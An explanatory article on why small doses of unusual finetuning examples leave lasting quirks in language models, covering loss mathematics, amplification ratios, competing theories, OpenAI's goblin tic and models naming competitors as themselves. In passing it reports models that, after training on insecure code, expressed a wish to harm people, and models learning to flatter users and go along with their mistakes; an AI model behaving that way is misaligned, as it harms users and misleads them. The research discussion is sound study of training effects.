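# How small amounts of unusual training examples leave lasting quirks in language models

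## What finetuning on examples does, and what counts as a disproportionate effect

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as general text predictors and become assistants through further training, much of it on example answers. Paid writers, translators and, increasingly, other language models produce these answers, and each source has its own quirks. A translator's English may be stiff, for example, and a model may overuse stock phrases. A model trained on such answers tends to learn the quirks along with the content. Sometimes it seems to learn them far more strongly than one would expect from the number of examples that contain them. Judging whether an effect is disproportionate requires knowing what the training does and how large an effect to expect.

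### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Mid-training follows, using a smaller, more selective mixture of data. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Next, in supervised finetuning (SFT), the model trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model generates its own complete answers (rollouts) instead of imitating examples. A grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well.

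Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage. The version with seven billion parameters that answers directly, without long reasoning, went through these:

| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion tokens |
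| SFT on answers with written-out reasoning | 2.27 million examples, 45.4 billion tokens |
| SFT on direct answers | 2.15 million examples, 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own rollouts, with scores |

Many finetuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains only a small add-on to it.

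SFT minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a prompt *x* and an example answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is the average of minus the log probability over the answer's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the answer after reading the prompt and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% probability contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 2% contributes 3.9. Training nudges the parameters to reduce the loss across all the demonstrations. Pretraining uses the same loss at a much larger scale (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025).

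*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target in supervised finetuning as a probability of 1 on the token that appears in the demonstration and 0 on every other token. A single demonstration doesn't show which phrases are the point of the answer and which are accidents of who wrote it, and the loss pushes up the probability of both alike.

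### Where the quirks come from

An artifact is a systematic quirk in a model's output that comes from how its training data was produced, rather than from anything the developer wanted to teach. One source is translationese, the ways translated text differs from text first written in that language. For example, an answer translated from German might begin "For the opening of an account you need your passport", where an English writer would start with "To open an account". A synthetic-data tell is a word, phrase or format that shows a model wrote the text, such as "a testament to patience" at the end of a sourdough recipe.

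Other quirks come from distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers or token probabilities of another (the teacher). Suppose the teacher writes "Wait, let me double-check" before every sum, even 2 + 2. The teacher's answers are all correct, but the student also learns to double-check sums that don't need it. Examples like these are off-distribution, meaning that their wording or habits differ systematically from the rest of the data or from what the model being trained would write itself.

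Distillation is ordinary practice. The reasoning answers in Olmo 3's finetuning data came mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Ettinger and colleagues spent some effort on removing their teachers' habits. They threw out answers that mentioned other developers, answers in which 5% or more of the characters were Chinese, and answers with extreme repetition, which turned up in about 0.1% of QwQ-32B's responses. Each round of filtering removed at most 1% of most of the data. The doses at issue, in other words, are often small. (Dose here means the amount of quirky data, as a share of the finetuning set or as a count of examples.)

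### The proportional baseline

Suppose that 2% of the answers in a finetuning set open with "Great question!" and that nothing in the prompts predicts which ones. A model that fits this data exactly will open 2% of its own answers that way. This follows from the loss. Let *a* be the true share of answers with the tic and *q* the probability that the model gives it. Treating the tic as a single yes-or-no event, the expected loss is

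$$-a\log q - (1-a)\log(1-q)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives *a*/*q* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only when *q* = *a*. With *a* at 2%, the expected loss is 0.098 if the model also says 2%. It rises to 0.149 if the model says 10%, and to 0.139 if the model says 0.1%. Exaggerating a rare tic raises the loss, and so does suppressing it. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the yes-or-no case. The choice of loss matters here: *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that looks at nothing except the probability of what actually occurred.

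That describes a model with the lowest possible loss. Real training may not reach that loss, and even if it does, users type prompts that were not in the training set, so the proportional baseline may not describe actual models.

In the cases where someone has checked, finetuning a model to imitate samples can teach it roughly how often to produce each output. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for single random numbers from named probability distributions. The untuned models did badly, often repeating a few outputs. The researchers then finetuned them on answers drawn at random from the right distributions, with fresh draws for each prompt. On kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on, the gap between their output and the target shrank by a median factor of two to four. This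 test was easier than learning how often to use a phrase such as "Great question!", because its prompts named the target distribution, and users don't specify such frequencies in their prompts.

The same baseline appears in an older experiment with image classifiers, even though they weren't asked for frequencies. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took 50,000 small pictures labeled "animal" or "object" and switched the label on 30% of the cats to "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and then showed it new pictures. The network labeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects but mislabeled few of the other animals, although none of the training labels identified cats.

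When something in the prompt predicts the quirk, the proportional rate is the rate among training examples with that kind of prompt. In the cat example, the wrong labels were 3% of the whole set but 30% of the cats, and the network matched the 30%. Comparing its results on cats with the overall 3% would wrongly suggest a tenfold exaggeration.

### The amplification ratio

Amplification is the output rate divided by the data rate:

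$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of the model's answers with the quirk}}{\text{share of the demonstrations with the quirk}}$$

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on 10,000 demonstrations, of which 200 open with "Great question!". The developer then samples 1,000 answers to fresh prompts of the same kind and finds the opening in 90. The output rate is 9% and the data rate is 2%, so the amplification is 4.5. Under the proportional baseline, the expected count is about 20, give or take four or five. A count of 26 might be due to chance, but 90 is too high for that.

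Concern about disproportionate effects predates chatbots. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) compared gender bias in a model's predictions with gender bias in its training set, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) also used the training statistics as its baseline. Some of the apparent amplification in this research came from mismatched comparisons. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that average amplification in an image-generating model dropped to 0.68% when the test prompts were exact copies of the training captions.

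The ratio can also be large because the model already had the tic. If it opened 8% of its answers with "Great question!" before finetuning, the 200 examples explain very little of the 9%. The cleanest check is to finetune a second copy of the model on the same demonstrations with the opening removed. A high dose also limits the ratio, because no output rate can exceed 100%. The amplification can be at most 50 at a dose of 2%, and at most 2 at a dose of 50%, so a ratio is hard to interpret without its dose.

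How often a quirk appears also depends on the sampling temperature. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that errors build up as a model continues from its own output, and people commonly compensate by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.6, a yes-or-no tic with a learned probability of 2% would appear in only about 0.15% of answers. A lower temperature can also make a quirk more common. Suppose "Great question!" begins just 2% of answers but is still the most common opening, because the other 98% begin in hundreds of different ways. At temperature zero the model always picks the likeliest token, so it could open every answer with "Great question!", a 50-fold amplification even if it had learned the frequencies perfectly. A fair measurement uses temperature 1, or at least reports the setting.

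### Ways to exceed the baseline

Once those explanations are out of the way, there remain three routes by which a quirk can really outgrow its share.

A quirk can spread to prompts unlike the ones it appeared with in training. Suppose every demonstration about tax law has a stiff, translated tone and no other demonstration does. The proportional effect would be stiff answers about tax and normal ones about cooking, so stiff answers about cooking would be disproportionate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this kind of spread. Training had rewarded goblin metaphors under one optional personality, and they also became more common without that personality.

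Training on a quirk can also produce a related but broader trait. A model trained on answers that compliment the user's question might become more willing to agree with the user's mistakes. The training examples contain no such agreement, so the new trait's rate in the data is zero and the ratio is undefined. The same is true of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In these cases, the only useful comparison is with a model trained on examples without the quirk.

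Later training can also make a tic more common. Suppose a grader gives slightly higher scores to answers with the tic, so that each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of it appearing. A tic that starts in 2% of answers would appear in 4% after one round, 7.5% after two, 14% after three, and 57% after six. The grader's scoring would have caused this increase in a tic that the finetuning data introduced.

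### A share of what?

Claims about tiny amounts of data often mix up two denominators, the finetuning set and all the text the model has ever seen.

Olmo 3's set of direct answers contains 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.06% of the roughly 6.1 trillion used over all the stages up to that point. If all 2.15 million of those answers carried a tic, and the finished model then showed the tic every time, the dose in the finetuning set would be 100%, the amplification would be exactly 1, and SFT would have done only what it is meant to do. The same result would sound astonishing if described as a share of all the training text, because less than a tenth of a percent of that text would have changed every answer. A 2% dose in the same set, about 43,000 answers, would be around a thousandth of a percent of all the text.

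These token shares are approximate. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a sibling model and derives one of its totals from Olmo 3's. Its totals include prompt tokens, which the model does not learn to imitate. Shares by token can also differ a good deal from shares by example if the quirky answers are unusually long.

The finetuning set is a better denominator than the pretraining data for judging whether an effect is disproportionate, because its prompts resemble what users will type and most pretraining text does not. But it isn't always clear which data to count as finetuning. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, which are effectively demonstrations. Olmo 3 also had two rounds of SFT. If a tic appeared in every direct answer and in none of the reasoning answers, the examples containing it would make up 100% of the second set, but 49% of the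 examples in both sets combined and only 7% of the tokens.

The change in the model's reasoning style supports counting the most recent training set. The model first trained on 45.4 billion tokens of long, written-out reasoning, then on 3.4 billion tokens of direct answers. Ettinger and colleagues report that after the second round, its answers were succinct and kept no trace of the reasoning format.

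## Theories of why a few examples can outweigh their share

Three main theories explain how a small dose of unusual examples could have more effect than the proportional baseline predicts. The first is that unexpected words change the model more during training. The second is that a constant habit is easier to learn than varied content. The third is that an odd answer is evidence about who is speaking, so the model also learns other things such a speaker would do. These theories could all be true at once, but they predict different results for some experiments. The worked numbers for each theory are illustrations, not measurements.

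### Surprise

Before it picks a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the demonstration's next token is *k*, the loss on that token is

$$-\log p_k = -z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

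Training moves the scores against the gradient, which raises the observed token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gave that token. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) states this textbook result.

A token that the model predicted at 0.95 therefore gets a push of 0.05, while a token predicted at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, about twenty times as large. A probability of 0.95 is realistic for text similar to what the model would write itself. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the tokens of their own correct answers an average probability between 0.90 and 0.95. If 2% of the tokens in a finetuning set are predicted at 0.01 and the rest at 0.95, that 2% supplies 29% of the total push.

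Those pushes act on the output scores, whereas training changes the parameters that produce them. The same pattern seems to hold for the parameters. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning, the size of the gradient over all parameters was also roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability.

But the push fades as the model learns. By the time the token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the push has halved, and at 0.95 it is down to 0.05. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, describe this as a linear decay. For a tic that appears in only some answers, there is also a push the other way. If a share *a* of the answers has the tic and the model gives it probability *q*, the average gradient on its score is

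$$a(q-1) + (1-a)q = q - a$$

If two of 100 training answers open with "Great question!" and the model initially gives the phrase a probability of 0.01%, each of those two answers pushes the phrase's logit up with a strength of almost 1. The other 98 together push it down with a strength of only about 0.01. The pushes balance when the probability reaches 2%, the phrase's share of the answers. So surprise can explain why a model picks up a tic quickly, but it can't by itself explain why the model would use the tic more often than the training answers do.

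To get an excess, the push has to land somewhere other than where it came from. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how training on prompt *x* with answer *y* changes the model's predictions on another prompt *x*′:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here η is the learning rate, 𝒢 is the output gradient derived above, 𝒦 measures how much the network's processing of the two prompts overlaps, and 𝒜 converts changes in scores to changes in log probability. A more surprising token produces a larger 𝒢, and 𝒦 determines which other prompts it affects. If 𝒦 were a single number, say 0.1 between a tax question and a cooking question, a surprising phrase in the tax answer would push on the cooking answer with a strength of about 0.1, twice the push that a familiar token exerts on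 its own prompt.

There is some evidence that surprising tokens cause changes far from the training topic. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expects one token and the demonstration contains another. They finetuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 19,000 correct answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, all written by a much larger model. Its average score on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5. When they gave less weight to tokens where the model's predictions were already confident, the score fell only to 80.1, and the gain in mathematics was about the same. In a pilot experiment, skipping the most extreme conflicts nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. These results support the account only indirectly, because they concern lost abilities rather than new quirks.

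The account's most distinctive prediction is that the same demonstrations should affect different models differently. On-model data (answers written by the model being trained) should change that model little, because it already assigns high probability to nearly every token, but the same answers might change another model a lot.

### Cheap features

A stiff tone is the same in every example that has it, whereas the facts differ from one example to the next. Suppose the content of each of 10,000 demonstrations moves the parameters by one unit, in a direction unrelated to the others. In 200 of them, a stiff tone adds one more unit, always in the same direction. The pushes from tone add up to 200 units, while those from content mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √10,000, or 100. A tone found in 2% of the examples has moved the parameters twice as far as all the content combined. Ridge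 regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, similarly shrinks the most rarely used features most.

The illustration leaves out the effect of the other 9,800 answers. They also share a tone, an ordinary one, and training on them counteracts stiffness as soon as it starts to show. The illustration is best read as an account of what a model learns first.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, ran an early controlled test of whether models learn style more easily than facts. They finetuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of LLaMA 2 on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. To see what the models had learned, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages so that each rewrite changed only the topic, the style or the facts. One rewrite turned a dry abstract about a tumor into casual chat about the same tumor.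 They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the original and the rewrite, before and after finetuning.

Topic and style accounted for most of the change. The models learned both within 1,000 to 10,000 documents, mainly in the first ten or so tokens of a text, and adjusting 0.02% of the parameters was enough. They learned facts slowly, and this required adjusting far more of the network. Raising the learning rate strengthened the bias toward academic, biomedical text but did not help the models learn facts. The shift in style was similar across topics, so a style learned from biomedical abstracts spread to text about other subjects.

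These models are old now, and every abstract in the finetuning set was academic and biomedical. The experiment therefore shows that models learn a style quickly when all the finetuning data shares it, but not that a few examples can have more influence than their share of the data would suggest.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, repeated the comparison on a stronger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reached a different view of why style is easy. They rewrote 1,500 short chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and finetuned separate models on 500 to 700 chats in each tone. Another model then read ten answers to the same prompt, one per tone, and matched them to the tones. It got 96.3% of the matches right, and all ten right 94.7% of the time. (The paper gives chance as 30%, but random one-to-one matching would average 10%.) They also finetuned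 Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events from 2024, too recent for it to know about. After this training, it answered only 11% of questions about the events correctly.

The two tasks differed in several ways that may help explain why style appeared easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a tone carries about five bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. The tone models were also trained and tested on chats, whereas the other models were trained on articles and tested with questions. In nearly 4,000 further experiments, the researchers varied the number and type of facts, the training format and the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data grew in step. Question-and-answer training worked much better than articles. When these factors were held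 equal, facts about a persona that the model was to play were no easier to learn than facts about real people, animals or companies.

Models can learn a quirk from few examples, probably because the quirk contains little information and every example repeats it, not because it is a matter of style. They should also need few examples to learn a single false fact that appeared in every answer.

There is evidence of this inside models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly finetuned models, including some trained on invented facts about baking cakes. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after finetuning, on the first few tokens of random web pages. Even on this unrelated text, the average difference revealed the finetuning topic. The baking model's difference pointed to words such as "culinary",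 and adding a stronger version of it to the model's activity made the model insert recipes into unrelated answers. The researchers attribute this constant bias to concepts shared by all the finetuning samples. When they removed the bias, the models did worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text.

### Inference about the speaker

A model trained on web text by surgeons, trolls, customer service agents and fictional robots can write in the voice of any of them. A persona is a set of traits that the model associates with one kind of speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that finetuning mostly determines which persona the model adopts when it answers as the assistant. They trace the idea to writing from 2022 onward.

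In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each finetuning example then acts as evidence, raising the weight of personas that would have given that answer and lowering the weight of those that would not. The user's prompt can shift the resulting distribution further.

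This would explain some strange results that Marks and colleagues cite. One model, after training to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and gave the number of US states as 38. People who used those names lived when there were 38 states, though the names themselves imply nothing about the number. Other models, after training to write insecure code, produced text expressing a wish to harm people. In one of these, GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behavior and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

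Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could matter so much under this account:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{n} \frac{P(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{unusual persona})}{P(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{ordinary persona})}$$

If the prior odds that the assistant is a flatterer are 1 to 1,000, and each answer is twice as likely to come from a flatterer as from an ordinary assistant, then ten answers multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten more answers raise the odds to about 1,050 to 1.

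The rest of the data then determines whether the count or the share of flattering answers matters. If the other answers are equally likely from both personas, as lines of plain code might be, each one multiplies the odds by 1, so only the count matters. Ten flattering answers have the same effect among a hundred neutral ones as among a million.

Answers without the phrase are evidence against the flatterer. Suppose a flatterer opens 2% of answers with "Great question!" and an ordinary assistant opens 1% that way. Each answer with the phrase doubles the odds that the answers come from a flatterer, and each answer without it multiplies those odds by 98/99, so it takes about 68 answers without the phrase to cancel one with it. The flatterer therefore becomes more likely only if the phrase opens more than about 1.4% of the answers. In a set of 10,000 demonstrations, a share of 1% would all but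 rule the flatterer out, and a share of 2% would make it all but certain.

Even then, the flatterer uses the phrase in only 2% of answers, so the phrase does not exceed its share of the training data, but the flatterer's other behavior, such as going along with users' mistakes, does.

The calculation includes only two personas. An ordinary assistant that says "Great question!" 2% of the time without being a flatterer would fit the data just as well, and how much flattery the model learns depends on whether pretraining made that assistant or the flatterer more plausible. Real training also repeats examples, and a strict Bayesian would not count the repeats as new evidence. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that finetuning is Bayesian conditioning "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". They also do not claim that the assistant is a single, coherent persona in every context.

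If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write it without becoming broadly malicious (a technique known as inoculation prompting). On the persona account, this is because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. But the result is weaker evidence for that account than it seems, because surprise could also explain it. The request leads the model to assign insecure code a higher probability, so training on that code changes the model less.

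### Where the accounts disagree

The theories differ on which clean data would weaken a quirk if a developer added it while keeping the number of quirky examples fixed. If surprise is the cause, the clean answers that matter are those where the quirk could have appeared but didn't, since they directly lower its probability. If easily learned features are the cause, even unrelated text should help, provided that the constant shift makes the model worse at predicting it. On the persona account, clean data helps only if it is evidence against the unusual speaker, but that evidence can take any form. For example, answers that politely correct the user's mistakes should make the model say "Great question!" less often, even if the phrase would never have fitted in those answers.

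The evidence on dilution is mixed. Zhang and Wu mixed Wikipedia text into their biomedical abstracts, which reduced the bias in topic and style only to a limited degree, perhaps because Wikipedia is also fairly formal. By contrast, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that adding ordinary pretraining text removed most of the constant bias, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well. A model can learn little about its assistant's character from random web text, so this result favors the explanation based on features that are easy to learn. But the researchers also measured the bias on web text, where training on web text would likely fix it first.

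If a developer deletes every answer containing "Great question!", no remaining token directly raises the phrase's probability, so under the first two accounts the model should mostly stop using it. Under the persona account, the phrase could survive because the remaining answers may still be evidence of the same persona, even if each is very weak evidence. In the illustration, about 700 answers that each raised the odds of that persona by 1% would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into even odds.

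**Unrelated traits appearing together.** The surprise theory doesn't predict which traits will appear together, except where the network processes different prompts in overlapping ways. Features that are easy to learn should mostly appear separately, as topic and style did for Zhang and Wu. The persona theory does predict which traits will appear together, namely those that go together in the people and characters of the pretraining text. A student model trained on answers from Google's Gemini might therefore take on a whole "Gemini" persona, although there is evidence from real training pipelines against a single persona of that kind. Traits can also transfer in hidden ways without a persona, since a student that starts from its teacher's own parameters provably moves toward the teacher even on unrelated data.

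Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trait spreads to new topics in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They finetuned five models on datasets that included unsafe answers to medical questions, then counted unsafe answers on topics outside the training data. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the rate of unsafe answers to medical questions predicted the rate for do-it-yourself questions, and nearly the same straight line fit all five models. Changing common training settings, such as the learning rate, moved models along the line but barely changed its slope.

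We would expect such regular spread if the models were adopting an unsafe persona. But the slope depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. It was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three, so a model could learn to give unsafe medical advice with less spread to other topics. A purely Bayesian account does not obviously explain this difference, because the training examples provided the same evidence about the speaker in both cases. Excessive flattery, by contrast, appeared on new topics about as often as on the trained ones, whichever layers the researchers updated.

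## Reports from deployed models: goblins, borrowed names and favorite words

Developers seldom explain publicly where their models' quirks came from, and outsiders can usually see only the models' answers. The fullest explanation so far is of a quirk involving goblins.

### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, while investigating complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare. If "goblin" had appeared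 in one answer in 10,000 before the launch, a 175% rise would bring it to fewer than three in 10,000.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time the company found where the goblins were concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which placed a system prompt (a standing instruction) before the conversation, asking for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

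$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

so a Nerdy answer mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other answer. The prompt's request for playful language explains some of that, but a third of the mentions came from answers without the prompt.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish how much higher, but even a slight preference can add up over many rounds of reinforcement learning.

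The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature mentions increased during training under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Training could produce this pattern by raising the word's score by a similar amount under every prompt. Adding 1 to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether it started at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Nerdy answers would still mention goblins far more often than ordinary answers, but both would mention them more than before. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. That is probably right, but the company published no comparison run without the reward, and a second influence that favored playful language under every prompt could also have made both rates rise together.

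OpenAI's account of how the tic could then reinforce itself has five steps:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as demonstrations for SFT.
5. The model trained on them produces the tic even more readily.

When the company searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

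The habit's return in GPT-5.5 is the best evidence in the report that demonstrations carried it forward, but that evidence is weak. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have reinforced the habit again. OpenAI published no run with the creature examples removed from the SFT data, so we can't tell how much those examples contributed. The habit also began with a reward, not a demonstration. The goblins are therefore not a clear case of a few training examples having a disproportionate effect.

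OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as a result. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Because it made both changes, if later models don't mention goblins, it will be unclear which change worked. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

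Outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of small tests. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten, and it never mentioned goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause, but ten samples can easily miss a rare tic. If one answer in 100 mentioned a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. Arena, a site where people compare models, had far more data and did find the rise in creature words, in a plot that the same post cites.

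A controlled experiment modeled on the goblins suggests that such a habit spreads to other prompts when the training prompt describes a generic assistant, but much less when it describes a persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on answers that all mentioned goblins, varying only the system prompt. When trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With persona prompts, the rates were 63.8% and 0.4%. One of the prompts tested was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the model trained with it also almost never mentioned goblins under other prompts.

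So a goblin habit learned through supervised training under a Nerdy prompt may not spread to other prompts at all. It did spread when the model was first trained on goblins with no system prompt. After that first round, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers outside the persona prompts, and a second round using only persona prompts raised this to 68.0%. OpenAI's loop could work similarly if rollouts written under the Nerdy prompt entered the SFT data without that prompt, but OpenAI didn't specify whether they did.

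The experiment used only supervised finetuning, and every demonstration included a goblin (a dose of 100%), so it can't show what a small dose would do. Under the training prompts, about six in ten answers included a goblin, an amplification of only about 0.6. The habit spread to varying extents.

### Models that give another model's name

Some models identify themselves as a competitor's product. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has called itself ChatGPT. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that in January 2026 users noticed that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes referred to itself as Claude, Anthropic's model.

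The broadest measurement comes from *Who do LLMs self identify as*, which tested 190 models with eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Each model gave 320 answers, so even a model that gives a wrong name 0.3% of the time has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name, so a minority of models must have much higher rates.

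*Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a smaller test of 102 models. It mostly used plain questions in English and Chinese, and it also counted names in the models' visible reasoning. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, used trickier questions. One asked the model to imagine a detective in a low-budget film pointing at the organization that made the model. If the model dodged, another model pressed it with up to three follow-up questions. The rates in *STEMMA* measure how easily a model misidentifies itself under pressure, not how often ordinary users would see this. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* added a test of the newer Kimi K3.

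| Model | Questions | Wrong name given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | Plain | 77% | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Plain | 39% | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |
| DeepSeek V3 | Plain | 16% | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Indirect | 82% | Krishna and Jain |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, then Qwen3.6-Plus | Indirect | 74%, then 14% | Krishna and Jain |
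| Kimi K2.5, then Kimi K2.6 | Indirect | 61%, then 11% | Krishna and Jain |
| Kimi K3, July 17, then July 20 | Plain | 4 of 10, then 0 of 40 | *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* |

The sharp drops suggest that developers can remove a wrong name quickly once they know about it. Kimi K3's wrong name disappeared within three days, probably because the company changed something on its servers. So a model that gives its own name correctly may still have learned from a competitor's answers.

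The popular explanation for these wrong names is distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In July, a senior White House official made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The results of the 190-model sweep fit this explanation. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, they named a Claude model 95 to 100% of the time. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* also describes experiments in which open models often took on the identity of GPT or Claude after finetuning on 1,000 of the teacher's everyday answers, even though the experimenters had dropped every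 answer that named a model or company.

The rival explanation is that the web now contains many chatbot transcripts, and a model trained on enough of them may identify itself as one of the famous chatbots. This would explain why so many early assistants named OpenAI as their developer. It also explains some cases better than distillation does. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the prompt was in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also prompted in Chinese, has identified itself as DeepSeek. Anthropic seems unlikely to have trained these models on DeepSeek's answers. It is more likely that assistants writing in Chinese are often DeepSeek in the models' training data. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time but used more than a dozen different names, which looks more like the lack of a settled identity than copying from a particular teacher.

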